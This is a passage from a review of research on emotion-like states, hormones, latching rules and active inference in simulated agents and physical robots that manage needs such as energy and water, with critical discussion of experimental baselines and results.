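Each agent has a body with stores of energy and water, but no surroundings. Each action raises or lowers one store by 1 or 2 points or leaves it unchanged, and the agent has to find out which action does what. In the version with modulators, the neurons that signal hunger and thirst each release a simulated chemical that fades gradually and makes other neurons more or less likely to fire.

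An automated search tuned both versions over lives of 1,000 turns. Parussel then picked one design of each kind and created 450 agents from each. Over 1,000 turns, the agents without modulators did slightly better on average. Over 10,000 turns, their networks gradually became inactive, and each agent repeated one action. The agents with modulators kept switching between the best action for energy and the best one for water.

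Parussel then tuned both versions again, with lives of random length up to 1,000 turns. The plain agents kept their advantage and no longer depended on modulators to stay active. Because all lives in the first search had the same length, it had found networks that only worked for about that long. Those first results alone could have led an experimenter to conclude that switching between needs requires neuromodulators.

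The modulators did seem to help with noise. Parussel added random errors of increasing size to the signals from the body, and measured how much energy and water the agents had gained by the end of their lives:

| Tuning | Modulators | Best result at any noise level | Worst result at any noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | No | 1,658 | 262 |
| Fixed lifetime | Yes | 1,538 | 533 |
| Varied lifetime | No | 1,552 | 227 |
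| Varied lifetime | Yes | 1,535 | 334 |

The agents without modulators did slightly better when there was little noise, and those with modulators did clearly better when there was a lot. But the search had tuned all the agents without noise. Tuning on varied lifetimes had removed the modulators' earlier advantage, so tuning with noise might remove this one too.

The number of agents also makes the results look more general than they are. All 450 agents of each kind came from one design, so the comparison is closer to one between two designs than one between two groups of 450. In the first pair, the network with modulators also had more computing per choice, because it made nine passes before each decision and the plain network made six. In the retuned pair, both networks made ten.

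Modulators couldn't replace learning. When Parussel switched off the network's other ways of adapting, the modulators made agents more likely to choose some action but didn't help them find the good ones. In a more realistic grid world, both kinds of agent did only slightly better than chance.

Parussel also tried to use modulators to switch an agent's attention between needs. The agents received a signal indicating which store to fill, but the experiment produced no interesting results. Parussel suspected that the scoring was at fault because it didn't penalise agents for filling the wrong store. A result from this experiment would have been the most useful for understanding how agents choose what to do next.

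### A latch in place of a mood

An agent can also switch too often. The simplest remedy is a latch, a rule that keeps an activity going after the need for it is first met. Suppose the small robot starts charging at 30 per cent. Without a latch, it leaves as soon as it is back above 30 per cent and soon has to return. With a strict latch, it stays until it reaches 80 per cent. But if somebody unplugs the station when the robot is at 75 per cent, it drives across the building to another station for the last 5 per cent.

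*Flexible latching* (Rohlfshagen and Bryson, 2010) adds a third threshold between the other two. If something interrupts the robot when its charge is above this threshold, the robot treats the need as met and reconsiders its priorities. If its charge is lower, it looks for another station.

The simulations tested the rule on five agents that could eat, drink, groom each other or explore. Eating and drinking took priority. An agent became hungry or thirsty when the relevant store fell below 200 units, and each store lost 0.1 units per step. Each condition had 15 trials of 5,000 steps.

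Without a latch, the agents spent an average of 443 steps eating and 443 drinking, and never groomed or explored. A latch that let them build up an extra 10 units didn't help. Those units lasted 100 steps, but a journey to food or water could take up to 212. When the latch let them build up an extra 100 units, which lasted 1,000 steps, the agents groomed for 468 steps and explored for 2,037.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson then interrupted the agents while they were meeting a need, and made them go elsewhere if they wanted to continue. These are the average numbers of steps spent exploring, with the latch still at 100 units:

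| Interruptions each time | Strict latch | Flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,119 | 1,723 |
| 3 | 57 | 1,458 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,222 |

The extra threshold worked best when set to the level at which the need first arose. With that setting, the agent reconsiders its priorities whenever something interrupts it, so the designer can leave the threshold out.

In a harsher test, the agents didn't start looking for food or water until a store had fallen to 40 units, and the latch was only 5 units. With two interruptions each time, agents with a strict latch were dead for an average of 4,551 of the 5,000 steps, compared with 861 for agents with a flexible latch. Letting a badly depleted need interrupt an equally important one reduced that average to 417.

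The benefit was smaller in a world where food and water appeared in random places. With a latch of 100 units, the flexible rule still nearly doubled the time spent exploring, from 689 to 1,289 steps, but made no significant difference to grooming. With a latch of 10 units, it made no significant difference to exploring or grooming. An earlier version of the paper, *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching* (Rohlfshagen and Bryson, 2008), suggests that there is little selection pressure for such mechanisms when opportunities are frequent and random.

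The agents without a latch were a weak baseline, and Rohlfshagen and Bryson admit that these agents may seem unrealistic. Comparing the two latches is more informative because both kinds of agent had the same needs, priorities and stores. This comparison shows that persistence and flexibility can come from a couple of thresholds and a memory of whether the agent is still refilling a store.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson suggest that drives and emotions in animals may themselves be a chemical latching system, which gives lasting direction to a nervous system that otherwise reacts from moment to moment. They therefore don't regard their latching rule as an argument against emotions. If they are right, the rule does one of the jobs of an emotion. It does so without changing what the agent perceives or how it learns, so an engineer who only wants steady behaviour doesn't need an emotion-like global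 state.

They also warn that every interruption still takes time and that an agent with more competing needs will interrupt itself more often, so they advise designers to keep the number of high-level motives small. Gros expected more intelligent machines to need more and finer emotions. That would be hard to reconcile with this advice if each emotion competed for control as these needs do.

### Whether any slow variable would do

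Each of these states suits the world its designers tested it in. Hunger helps where crowds around food are deadly, and Gadanho's signals help where energy is available only for a moment. Gros was more interested in agents that face situations their designers didn't foresee, which none of these experiments tests.

The baselines may be weak partly because researchers who mainly want to show that an emotion model works have little reason to spend months improving the agent without one. Moerland and colleagues noted in 2017 that work on emotion in learning agents had fallen between machine learning and emotion modelling, with no framework to connect the different models.

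Most of the useful states in these experiments are slowly changing variables that carry information from the recent past. The latch records that the agent hasn't finished topping up, and the count of contests records who won. Both are useful without the wide-ranging effects of an emotion-like state. The best case for those effects is Scheutz's mood, because it lets failures at one task influence decisions about another.

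That can be an advantage when failures share a cause. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the small robot has a faulty power supply. Each action fails 80 per cent of the time with the fault and 20 per cent of the time without it. The robot fails to open a door and then fails to pick up a box. If it keeps a separate record for each action, its estimate of the chance that a third action will fail stays at 26 per cent. If it takes into account that one fault may explain both failures, the estimated chance of a fault rises to 64 per cent, and the estimated chance that the third action will fail rises to 58 per cent.

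A bad mood would push the robot's decisions in the same direction using few resources. But if the robot had failed only because the door was locked and the box was too heavy, the mood would make it needlessly timid. With an explicit estimate of the chance of a fault, the robot could avoid some of these mistakes by checking its voltage and revising the estimate. That estimate would itself resemble an emotion-like state in some ways, because it would be a single, lasting variable that affects many decisions.

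A modern agent with a recurrent network might learn such an estimate, as Yoshida's agents learned to keep track of food that moved. Metoyer's 2026 experiment tested only drives, which didn't change how the agents learned. To test an emotion-like state, an experimenter could train two recurrent agents of the same size in a building where faults sometimes affect everything at once. One of them would have a built-in mood that also changes its learning rate. If the mood only saves the agent from discovering the common cause, that agent's advantage should disappear with enough training.

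## Agents that act on their own uncertainty

A robot that estimates how likely its actions are to fail tracks its own uncertainty. Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory, makes such uncertainty part of every decision. If the theory is right, Gros and his opponents may be describing the same mechanism, because a single rule for staying within survival limits would also produce curiosity and something like moods.

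### One score with two parts

An active inference agent has a model of how its body and surroundings cause what it senses. The designer writes the agent's preferences into this model as probabilities. For example, the small robot's designer might give the battery reading "charged" a probability of 95 per cent and "low" a probability of 5 per cent. The robot looks for plans that will produce the readings it treats as probable. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, the reward for an observation is the logarithm of this preferred probability.

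The agent compares plans by their expected free energy, G, and a lower G is better. Leaving out a constant, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, write it as

−G = expected preference + expected information

Expected preference is the average log probability of the readings the plan should produce. Expected information is how much those readings should reduce the agent's uncertainty about its situation. Both come from log probabilities, so the agent can add them directly.

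Suppose the robot gives the unexplored room a 50 per cent chance of containing a charging station, and will see at once whether it does. Finding out is worth ln 2, or 0.69. If the battery is low and the room has no station, the robot ends up with a low reading.

| Battery | Plan | Preference | Information | Total (−G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Known station | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Low | Unexplored room | −1.52 | 0.69 | −0.83 |
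| Full | Known station | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Full | Unexplored room | −0.05 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

When its battery is low, the robot goes to the station it knows. When its battery is full, both plans leave it charged, so their preference scores are equal and the robot chooses the plan it expects to learn more from. The same applies whenever all plans meet an agent's needs equally well, even if there is little to learn. The robot therefore explores once it is safe, without Gros's emotional control.

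The formula also keeps a robot from staying in front of a blank wall, as one that only minimised surprise would, because there is nothing left to learn there. The robot wouldn't stay in front of a flickering screen either, because random flicker is unpredictable but reveals nothing about the robot's situation.

The designer still controls how much the robot explores. If the designer set the preferred probability of a charged battery below 80 per cent, the robot would enter the room even with a low battery. Setting the strength of the robot's preferences is therefore much like choosing the size of an exploration bonus.

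Supporters of active inference say that the information term follows from the theory's first principles and doesn't have to be added. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) repeat this claim in *Sophisticated Learning*, but they also note that researchers have proposed several versions of expected free energy that aren't always equivalent. One treats information-seeking differently. Gros's opponents can fairly count −G as an explicit objective, but it isn't survival alone, since the robot would value information that never helped it stay charged.

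### Confidence as a state of good or bad

The agent chooses among its scored plans with the softmax rule Doya used, but with −G in place of value. The setting γ, which controls randomness, now represents the agent's confidence in its plans. When the battery is full, reducing this confidence by lowering γ from 4 to 0.2 cuts the robot's chance of entering the room to explore from 94 per cent to 53 per cent.

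Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, propose that an agent can estimate its confidence in its plans from how well its model of its own actions is working, and use that estimate to judge whether it is in a good or a bad state. They call the signal that updates the estimate affective charge. It is positive when events make the agent more confident in its plans and negative when they make it less confident, whereas an ordinary measure of error shows only how far a result was from the prediction.

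Hesp and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated T-maze. In the usual version, one arm holds a reward, another holds nothing, and a cue in a third arm shows where the reward is. Their agent had to learn which context it was in, and then they reversed it. Because the agent keeps an estimate of how well it is doing, it can adjust its confidence before it acts instead of waiting for each new plan to fail. They present the simulation as a first demonstration that the model behaves plausibly, and leave fitting it to real behaviour and brain activity for later.

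This kind of confidence has most of the features of an emotion-like state. It can outlast the event that changed it, many kinds of failure can lower it, and it affects every choice. It also varies in strength and can be positive or negative. But in this model it mainly affects choice.

An earlier proposal, *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, also covers learning. It defines an agent's emotional state as positive when its free energy, roughly the mismatch between its beliefs and what it senses, is falling. A robot whose mismatch has just dropped from 5 to 3 is therefore in a better emotional state than one whose mismatch has risen from 1 to 2, even though the second robot understands its surroundings better. The agent also uses this state to detect unexpected changes in the world and adjust how much it learns from new evidence.

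Human feelings don't fit either formula neatly. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) found that people's feelings during learning tasks depended on the reward, how it compared with what they expected, and how it compared with what they could have had. Confidence in a plan wasn't one of these factors, although a good result will often raise it. People also preferred options that had made them feel better, even after accounting for the reward those options gave. This supports a role for feelings in human choice, but it doesn't show that those feelings are confidence.

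### A hormone that raises the target

In *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, Khan and Lowe (2024) gave an active inference agent a simulated version of cortisol, a stress hormone. The agent has two needs, energy and company, each represented by a number between 0 and 1 that falls by 0.03 at every step. It dies if its energy reaches 0. At each step, food has a 20 per cent chance of appearing, and so does a friend. The agent can eat, play or explore. Eating adds 0.4 to energy if food is there, and playing adds 0.4 to company if a friend is there. Exploring adds to neither, but guarantees that both food and a friend will be there at the next step.

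Cortisol rises when the agent's observations become more surprising and when it can't clearly tell its best action from its worst. In one version, cortisol adjusts the energy set point, which starts at 0.7. In another, it also slows learning. At a cortisol level of 0.4, for example, the learning rate falls from 0.05 to 0.03.

Khan and Lowe ran each of four agents ten times for up to 300 steps:

| Agent | Average share of the run survived | Share of actions spent exploring |
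|---|---|---|
| No learning, no hormone effect | 41% | 0% |
| Learning only | 68% | 35% |
| Hormone adjusts the set point, no learning | 89% | 0% |
| Hormone adjusts the set point and the learning rate | 96% | 33% |

The basic agent ate only when it strongly believed it was hungry, which was often too late when food was scarce. Cortisol raised its target, so it ate earlier and built up a reserve. This worked better than learning and needed very little computing.

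It is less clear that the agent needed a hormone. The average set point rose to 0.81 in the agent that didn't learn, but Khan and Lowe didn't test an agent with a set point fixed at 0.81. If such an agent survived as long, the benefit would come from a larger reserve rather than from stress. Adding the effect on learning raised survival by only 7 percentage points, which is within the uncertainty of so few runs. The agent with both effects also met its need for company poorly.

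The exploration figures are awkward for active inference because the two agents that couldn't learn never explored, even when they were confident that their needs were satisfied. This is probably because the only hidden fact in their model was whether they were hungry, playful or satisfied, and the model predicted that exploring would reveal little about that. Expected free energy rewards an agent for learning only about things in its model, so a robot gets no such reward for exploring a room that its model leaves out.

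Simulated cortisol is close to an emotion-like global state because it builds up over time, responds to surprises of any kind, and changes both the agent's needs and its learning. Khan and Lowe's stressed agent learns more slowly, whereas Christov-Moore and colleagues want stress to make an agent's model easier to revise. Slower learning protects an agent from overreacting to bad luck, but faster learning helps when the world has really changed, so an agent that can't tell which has happened may learn at the wrong speed.

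### Planning to learn

Hodson and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which an agent must learn how its world works before it dies. It lives on a grid of 100 squares and needs food, water and sleep. Their locations depend on the season, which has a 5 per cent chance of changing at each step. The agent can see the season only from a hill in the middle of the grid. It dies if it goes 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep. Each life lasts at most 100 steps, and the agent keeps what it has learned for the next one.

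The team's new algorithm, Sophisticated Learning, predicts what the agent would learn from each possible sequence of actions, including what later observations would reveal about earlier ones. For example, if the agent finds food without knowing the season, it often goes straight to the hill, where it can find out. If the hill is two steps away, there is a 90 per cent chance that the season hasn't changed on the way, so the agent can work out when to expect food where it found it.

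The researchers compared it with three other algorithms, all of which looked up to nine steps ahead. Sophisticated Inference, the algorithm it extends, seeks information about the current season but doesn't plan how to improve its model. Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning takes its uncertainty about the world into account but values information only if it leads to more reward. The last algorithm adds a bonus for visiting less familiar squares. These are the estimated average numbers of steps survived:

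| Algorithm | 20th life | 40th life |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated Learning | 27.4 | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated Inference | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive learning | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| Bayes-adaptive learning with a bonus | 24.9 | 27.6 |

By its 40th life, the agent that planned to learn was surviving 8 per cent longer than Sophisticated Inference and 35 per cent longer than the plain reward-seeker. Curiosity helped most when it was about something the agent could use. The bonus made the reward-seeker do worse because it was no larger for the hill than for any other unfamiliar square.

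Sophisticated Inference eventually caught up. The gap between the two was smaller in 15 other layouts, with 26.2 steps versus 25.0 in the 40th life. Hodson and colleagues designed the main task to suit their algorithm, so its lead there may overstate its general advantage.

The reward-seeker survived slightly longer than the other agents in the first few lives, while they were spending time on the hill. It also beat Sophisticated Inference when the researchers told both agents where everything was in each season, probably because Sophisticated Inference still valued information and so went to the hill too often. An information term can therefore make up for a short planning horizon while there is much to learn, as the recency bonus did for Singh and colleagues' worm-eating agents, but it can distract the agent later.

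Curiosity didn't protect the agents from bad early luck. Some connected a resource with the wrong season, based their plans on that mistake and died before they could correct it. They planned well given their beliefs, but nothing made them doubt those beliefs enough. Hodson and colleagues suggest that future agents should track their confidence in their beliefs, or reset beliefs that keep failing. A lasting state of low confidence might serve this purpose.

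### Deciding which need comes first

Solms and colleagues use a version of this approach to argue that acting on uncertainty could amount to feeling. Their agent has three needs in a simple virtual world. It can't observe its body directly, so it infers its needs from limited signals. At each step it puts one need first, taking into account its other needs and the opportunities around it. Similarly, a lecturer may notice a full bladder only when the lecture ends, unless the need becomes acute.

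The agent chooses a plan for the need it has put first and compares the results with what it expected. If they don't match, it can change the plan or put another need first. It handles its remaining needs with fixed routines.

Solms and colleagues think this flexibility matters most when instinct fails. In their example of a burning building, breathing automatically doesn't help. Without a signal of whether things are getting better or worse, only animals that happened to do the right thing would survive. An animal with such a signal can change direction in time. This is a good argument for monitoring progress, but Keramati and Gutkin's reward, which is the fall in the drive, already does that.

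*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, tests the idea of putting one need first. The agent had a limited amount of accuracy to share among four signals from its body, one of which carried no information about any need. With an even split, each signal was correct 65 per cent of the time. When the agent instead made the signal for its most urgent need 90 per cent accurate, leaving the others at about 57 per cent, the share of 60-step episodes it survived rose from 20 to 41 per cent. Improving the signal for its least urgent need was worse than an even split.

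A follow-up compared this shift in accuracy with changing the agent's preferences. The agent had to balance hunger, thirst and oxygen, and it lost oxygen whenever it entered the water to drink. On average, it completed 56 per cent of each 120-step episode with neither method, and 83 per cent when it made its most urgent signal more accurate. Making food or water more attractive as the matching need grew gave 67 per cent, though that gain could have been due to chance. Combining the two methods gave 94 per cent. In 72 further layouts, both methods improved survival on average. Grimbly and colleagues point out that reproducing an animal's behaviour in a model doesn't show which mechanism the animal uses.

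Solms defines affect as a change in how reliable an agent's signals seem. Timmer's master's thesis, *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation* (2024), built this definition into a simulated creature that needs food and warmth. The creature could prioritise one need depending on the other and on its surroundings, but Timmer offers this only as a proof of concept.

These experiments support the claim about control, because an agent with limited senses does better if it attends to its most urgent need. But its attention shifts as soon as another need becomes more urgent. This attention changes perception and choice together, and it doesn't have to last as a mood does.

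### A place that only seems to help

Solms and colleagues also propose a test for feeling, based on animal experiments. Zebrafish return to places where experimenters have given them drugs, such as cocaine, that they don't need to survive. Many scientists take this as a sign that the fish like how the drugs feel. In an informal vote at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, experts on animal and artificial consciousness chose this kind as the most convincing single test.

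In the artificial version of the test, a place still gives off signals that used to mean a need was about to be met, but the place no longer meets that need. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would infer that the place was helping and keep going back until the need grew too strong for the signals to mislead it. They don't report having run the test.

The predicted behaviour would be easy to produce without feeling. Suppose the small robot has seen a green light on 20 visits to charging stations, and 19 of those visits charged its battery. Somebody then puts the same light on a dummy station. If the robot only tallies its visits, its estimated chance of charging falls below 50 per cent after 19 failures at the dummy.

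Solms and colleagues accept this problem. They note that an agent with a faulty sensor could pass the test without any experience, so passing alone cannot establish whether an agent feels. They want to settle the question by examining the agent's mechanism instead. In their view, a state is a feeling if it is good or bad from the agent's own point of view, differs in kind from the agent's other needs and becomes prominent when it matters.

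That argument depends on a disputed view of consciousness, as Solms and colleagues acknowledge. A robot with noisy gauges for charge and temperature, and a rule for dealing with the more urgent one, meets a simple version of all three conditions, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. The claim about control doesn't depend on whether the robot feels anything. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* defines affect as positive or negative states that influence motivation, learning and action, and an agent could have those even if Solms and colleagues were wrong about feeling.

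A sceptic can object that calling confidence an emotion adds no mechanism, even to the account of control. An agent whose γ falls after a run of failures behaves the same whether its designer calls γ a mood, confidence or inverse temperature. The objection is especially strong against Solms and colleagues' agent. In a footnote, they explain that the agent doesn't represent its own uncertainty, which is only a property of its beliefs, and that it adjusts its plans in response to new observations. An engineer applying Anderson and Adolphs's acid test would therefore find no separate confidence variable to change.

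Hesp and colleagues' agent estimates its own confidence, γ. An engineer could fix γ at its best constant value and see whether the agent copes less well when the context reverses. If it does, changing confidence helps to control the agent, whatever it is called. In Grimbly and colleagues' August experiment, directing accuracy to the most urgent need doubled survival while γ stayed at 16, so some of the benefits attributed to affect don't depend on changing confidence.

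## Robots that must keep themselves running

Designers gave the simulated agents in the last section unreliable senses. A physical robot misreads colours, skids and bumps into things without being designed to, so it is a harder test of emotion-like states. A standard version of this test in robotics is the two-resource problem.

The robot's control program contains two numbers that stand for needs, such as energy and water, and both run down steadily. Its arena contains two kinds of resource, for example red and green balls, and each kind restores a different number when the robot reaches it. If either number goes outside its limits, the robot "dies", meaning only that the experimenters end the run. The robot has to decide which resource to visit and when to leave it. If it leaves too early, it dithers between the two, and if it stays too long, it may die because the other number has run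 too low.

Researchers usually score a robot by how long it survives and by its average comfort, which measures how close its needs are to their set points. An ordinary average can score a dead robot above a living one. If one robot has full energy but no water, and another has 40 per cent of each, the first is dead but averages 50, while the survivor averages 40. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two levels multiplied together, which gives the dead robot 0 and the survivor 40. Discomfort is 100 minus the geometric mean.

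Lewis and Cañamero also measure how persistent and how opportunistic a robot is. A robot is persistent if it carries on with one need after the other has become more urgent, and opportunistic if it starts on the less urgent need, perhaps because it happens to be near the right resource.

### A rival and a predator

Much of this research comes from Lola Cañamero's group at the University of Hertfordshire. In AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Agents that Want and Like* (2005), Orlando Ávila-García and Cañamero describe a Lego robot that needs food and warmth. Dark patches on the floor of its one-metre-square arena stand for food, and bright patches stand for heat. The robot pursues whichever need has the stronger motivation, calculated as

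motivation = deficit × (1 + α × cue)

The cue measures how strongly the robot senses the matching resource, and α sets how much that counts. Both range from 0 to 1.

This rule had worked when the robot was alone, but it could fail when a second robot competed for the same patches. Sometimes the robot kept returning to one resource while its other need grew, which could eventually kill it. At other times the rival pushed it off a patch while it was feeding.

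Ávila-García and Cañamero added a simulated hormone whose level rises with the robot's risk of death and with the sight of the rival. As the hormone rises, α falls. Suppose α starts at 1, and the robot is standing on food but can't sense any heat. It has an energy deficit of 0.5 and a warmth deficit of 0.8. Its motivation to eat is 1.0 and its motivation to get warm is 0.8, so it keeps eating. If the hormone reaches 0.7, α drops to 0.3 and the motivation to eat drops to 0.65, so the robot goes to look for heat.

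The hormone can also switch off the robot's bumpers when it faces the rival, but only if the robot's needs are well met. With its bumpers off, the robot doesn't back away. In 16 runs of about five minutes, the robot went back to meeting its needs in a workable cycle. As the rival approached, the robot would leave a patch and drive straight at the rival, then push if it was in good condition and turn away if it wasn't. An observer might call the pushing aggression and the turning away fear.

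This hormone isn't an emotion-like state, because it has no memory. Its level is the sum of two current readings, so it disappears when they do. A second experiment used a hormone that lasts. The robot had a third need, to avoid damage, and another robot, the predator, chased and bumped into it. The robot could repair itself in one corner, the nest. Its forward-facing sensor seldom detected the predator, and without a hormone the robot gave repairs too little priority even when the predator was in sight.

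Each sighting of the predator now released a hormone that made the robot's damage seem worse than it was. The hormone level fell by 2 per cent at every step, halving in about nine seconds. The robot spent more time looking for the nest and recovering there, and it broke off meals more often to do so. Ávila-García and Cañamero report that the robot also kept its needs within limits better than the one without the hormone.

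The hormone records how recently and how clearly the robot saw the predator. The robot without the hormone had no such record, so the comparison shows that remembering a danger helps, but not whether the memory has to work like a hormone. Ávila-García and Cañamero argue that hormones have an advantage over learning and evolution, in which new solutions overwrite old ones. A hormone temporarily changes what the same controller does, and the original behaviour returns when the hormone fades. This is an advantage over a learner without memory, but a learner that received the predator record as an input could also switch between behaviours.

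### Pleasure as a weight on perception

Lewis and Cañamero used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an arena two metres square. The robot recognises red balls as food and green balls as drink. Its food and drink deficits each grow by 0.4 points a second on a scale of 100, and each bite or sip reduces the matching deficit by 10 points. A robot that starts 20 points short of both and finds nothing lasts 3 minutes 20 seconds.

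The robot's motivations follow the same formula, but α now represents pleasure. In three versions of the robot, α is fixed at 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6, so pleasure does not depend on whether a need is being met. In the fourth, α is the level of a hormone divided by 100, and the robot releases this hormone when a need starts to improve. One bite adds about 16 units to a background level of 10, which raises α from 0.10 to 0.26. Half of the extra hormone disappears every 3.3 seconds, so α falls to 0.18 about three seconds after the bite.

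More pleasure makes the robot stay longer at a resource. Suppose it is eating, with a food cue of 1, and is 50 points short of water but can't see any. It leaves when its energy deficit falls below about 45 if α is 0.1, but stays until the deficit is about 31 if α is 0.6.

In the first set of experiments, four balls of each kind were in plain view around the walls. In the second, a box blocked the robot's view across the arena, with food on one side and drink on the other. Each version had ten runs of up to six minutes in each arena, and no robot died in the arena without the box.

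| α | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, hard arena | Deaths, hard arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Set by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

In the hard arena, the highest pleasure setting gave the lowest average discomfort but twice as many deaths as the middle one. A robot with a high α satisfies one need thoroughly while letting the other get close to the limit, which is dangerous when the next resource takes time to find. *Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders* therefore oversimplifies when it summarises the study as finding that high pleasure improved viability.

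The hormone didn't produce the best result in either arena. Five deaths against two is weak evidence that it was worse, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in about a third of such experiments. Lewis and Cañamero also point out that they hadn't tuned the hormone's settings for performance. But the most successful version in the hard arena used a constant, which isn't a state even if it's called pleasure.

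Their better argument is that the hormone lets a designer adjust persistence and opportunism separately. With a fixed α, the two tend to rise together. The hormone robot was about as persistent as the robot with α at 0.35, but only about as opportunistic as the one with α at 0.1, because the hormone is high just after a bite, when the robot is beside the food, and low while it is walking around. This flexibility is useful, though a rule with one α for eating and drinking and another for searching would provide it too.

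### Pleasure without nourishment

The third set of experiments added pleasure that didn't depend on nutrition, as if one resource simply tasted good. Consuming it released an extra 40 units of hormone. Lewis and Cañamero also reduced the value of each bite or sip from 10 points to 7. In the arena with equal resources, extra pleasure from drinking lowered average discomfort from 47.4 to 43.4, and no robot died with or without it. The other arena had six food balls and only two drink balls, and the results there were more interesting:

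| Extra pleasure | Discomfort | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 4 of 10 |
| From drink, which was scarce | 50.1 | 1 of 10 |
| From food, which was plentiful | 52.2 | 3 of 10 |

Extra pleasure from the scarce drink made the robot stock up whenever it found some. More surprisingly, extra pleasure from the plentiful food also lowered discomfort. Because the robot ate more, thirst was its most urgent need for longer, so it also drank more when it reached the drink. The difference in deaths between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

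Lewis and Cañamero acknowledge that they could have got a similar effect in this arena by making the ordinary hormone release larger for one need. They think separate pleasures would matter more if food varied in nutritional value or took time to digest. Separate pleasures could also lead a robot to become attached to something that tastes wonderful but does it no good. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent overate for much the same reason.

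None of this tests what a robot does when no need is pressing. Pleasure only multiplies a deficit, so when both deficits are zero, both motivations are zero no matter how high α is. The robot then only returns to a neutral posture. It wanders only to look for food or drink. The study shows that pleasure can make a robot take more of something than its most urgent need requires, but it doesn't establish Gros's claim that emotions give an agent reasons to explore.

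### Hormones that adjust themselves

A fixed hormone system has the same problem as a fixed α, because the best settings depend on the arena. Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2017), in *A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots*, let a robot adjust its own sensitivity to its hormones. The robot, a wheeled Koala, had simulated energy, health and temperature. It lost a point of energy every second, lost health when it touched things and heated up when it moved fast.

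They compared three versions. The basic robot responds directly to its needs and to what it senses. The second version adds a hormone for each need, plus a fourth that rises with all its drives together, makes it faster and reduces its tendency to avoid obstacles. The third version also changes how sensitive it is to each hormone:

new sensitivity = old sensitivity × hormone level / σ

If a hormone stays 1 per cent above the constant σ, the robot's sensitivity to it doubles in about 70 updates. If the hormone stays below σ, the sensitivity shrinks. A robot that is often short of energy therefore becomes increasingly sensitive to energy shortages. The biological inspiration is epigenetics, in which experience changes how strongly an organism's genes are expressed.

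Each run lasted about ten minutes. All three versions coped in a simple arena, but the others were harder. A dash means that Lones and colleagues mention no deaths:

| Challenge | Basic | Hormones | Self-adjusting hormones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light objects in the way | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Resources that move | 10 of 10 | – | – |
| Alternating heat and cold | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| One resource scarce | 4 of 15 | – | – |
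| Energy available only briefly | 15 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The self-adjusting robot survived partly by developing tactics that nobody had programmed. When the resources moved, its first chases made it overheat, so it became very sensitive to its temperature and stayed still until one came close. It then chased at full speed for about four seconds and succeeded 87 per cent of the time. The version with ordinary hormones chased for about 14 seconds and succeeded 72 per cent of the time. The basic robot succeeded 13 per cent of the time.

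In the arena with alternating heat and cold, seven of the ten self-adjusting robots learned to fill up on energy during the cold periods and lie dormant during the hot ones. The other three stayed beside the energy source. Each robot's tactic depended on how much health it had lost in the first few cycles. Later losses didn't change the tactic, so an unlucky start could leave a robot with the wrong one for the rest of its run.

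These are the best results for emotion-like control in a physical robot. The fourth hormone has some features of an emotion-like state, since any need can raise it, it lasts for a while after its trigger has gone, and it affects both speed and avoidance. The changes in sensitivity last much longer, but they alter how the robot responds to its needs, and the robot in this study has no separate learning process that they could influence.

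The result from the simple arena fits Gros's prediction least well. With energy close at hand and few obstacles, the self-adjusting robot became less sensitive to its health and temperature. It then spent its time parked beside the energy source or circling it tightly, even when it wasn't charging. Its comfort was slightly higher than that of the other two robots. Gros had expected this behaviour from an agent that cared only about survival and had no emotional control, but this robot had the richest hormone system of the three. It stayed near the energy source because all its hormones served its survival variables, and staying there was good for those variables.

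It is also unclear how much the hormones contributed. The basic robot couldn't use the fourth hormone to speed up, which is one reason it rarely caught anything, and it couldn't adapt during a run. A stronger comparison would be with a robot that adjusts the same speeds and sensitivities by ordinary trial and error. The self-adjusting rule is quick and needs little computing, so a robot using it might still do better in a ten-minute run.

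In all these designs, the hormones mostly change how strongly the robot responds to what it senses. *A Flexible Component-Based Robot Control Architecture for Hormonal Modulation* (Hickton, Lewis and Cañamero, 2017) proposes letting hormones act directly on the sensors and motors, much as stress widens an animal's pupils. One hormone could make a robot move faster, check its surroundings more often and forget nearby obstacles sooner. This would come closer to a global state, but the paper presents the design without experimental results.

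### A robot that hides from the light

*A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling* (Krichmar, 2013) describes a robot that explores without simulated needs, unlike the Hertfordshire robots, which explore because they are hungry or thirsty. It is an iRobot Create, a wheeled robot related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, with a laser range finder and a small laptop. A simple neural network on the laptop chooses among four ready-made behaviours. Krichmar counts following a wall and looking for the docking station as anxious, and counts crossing open space and approaching an object as curious.

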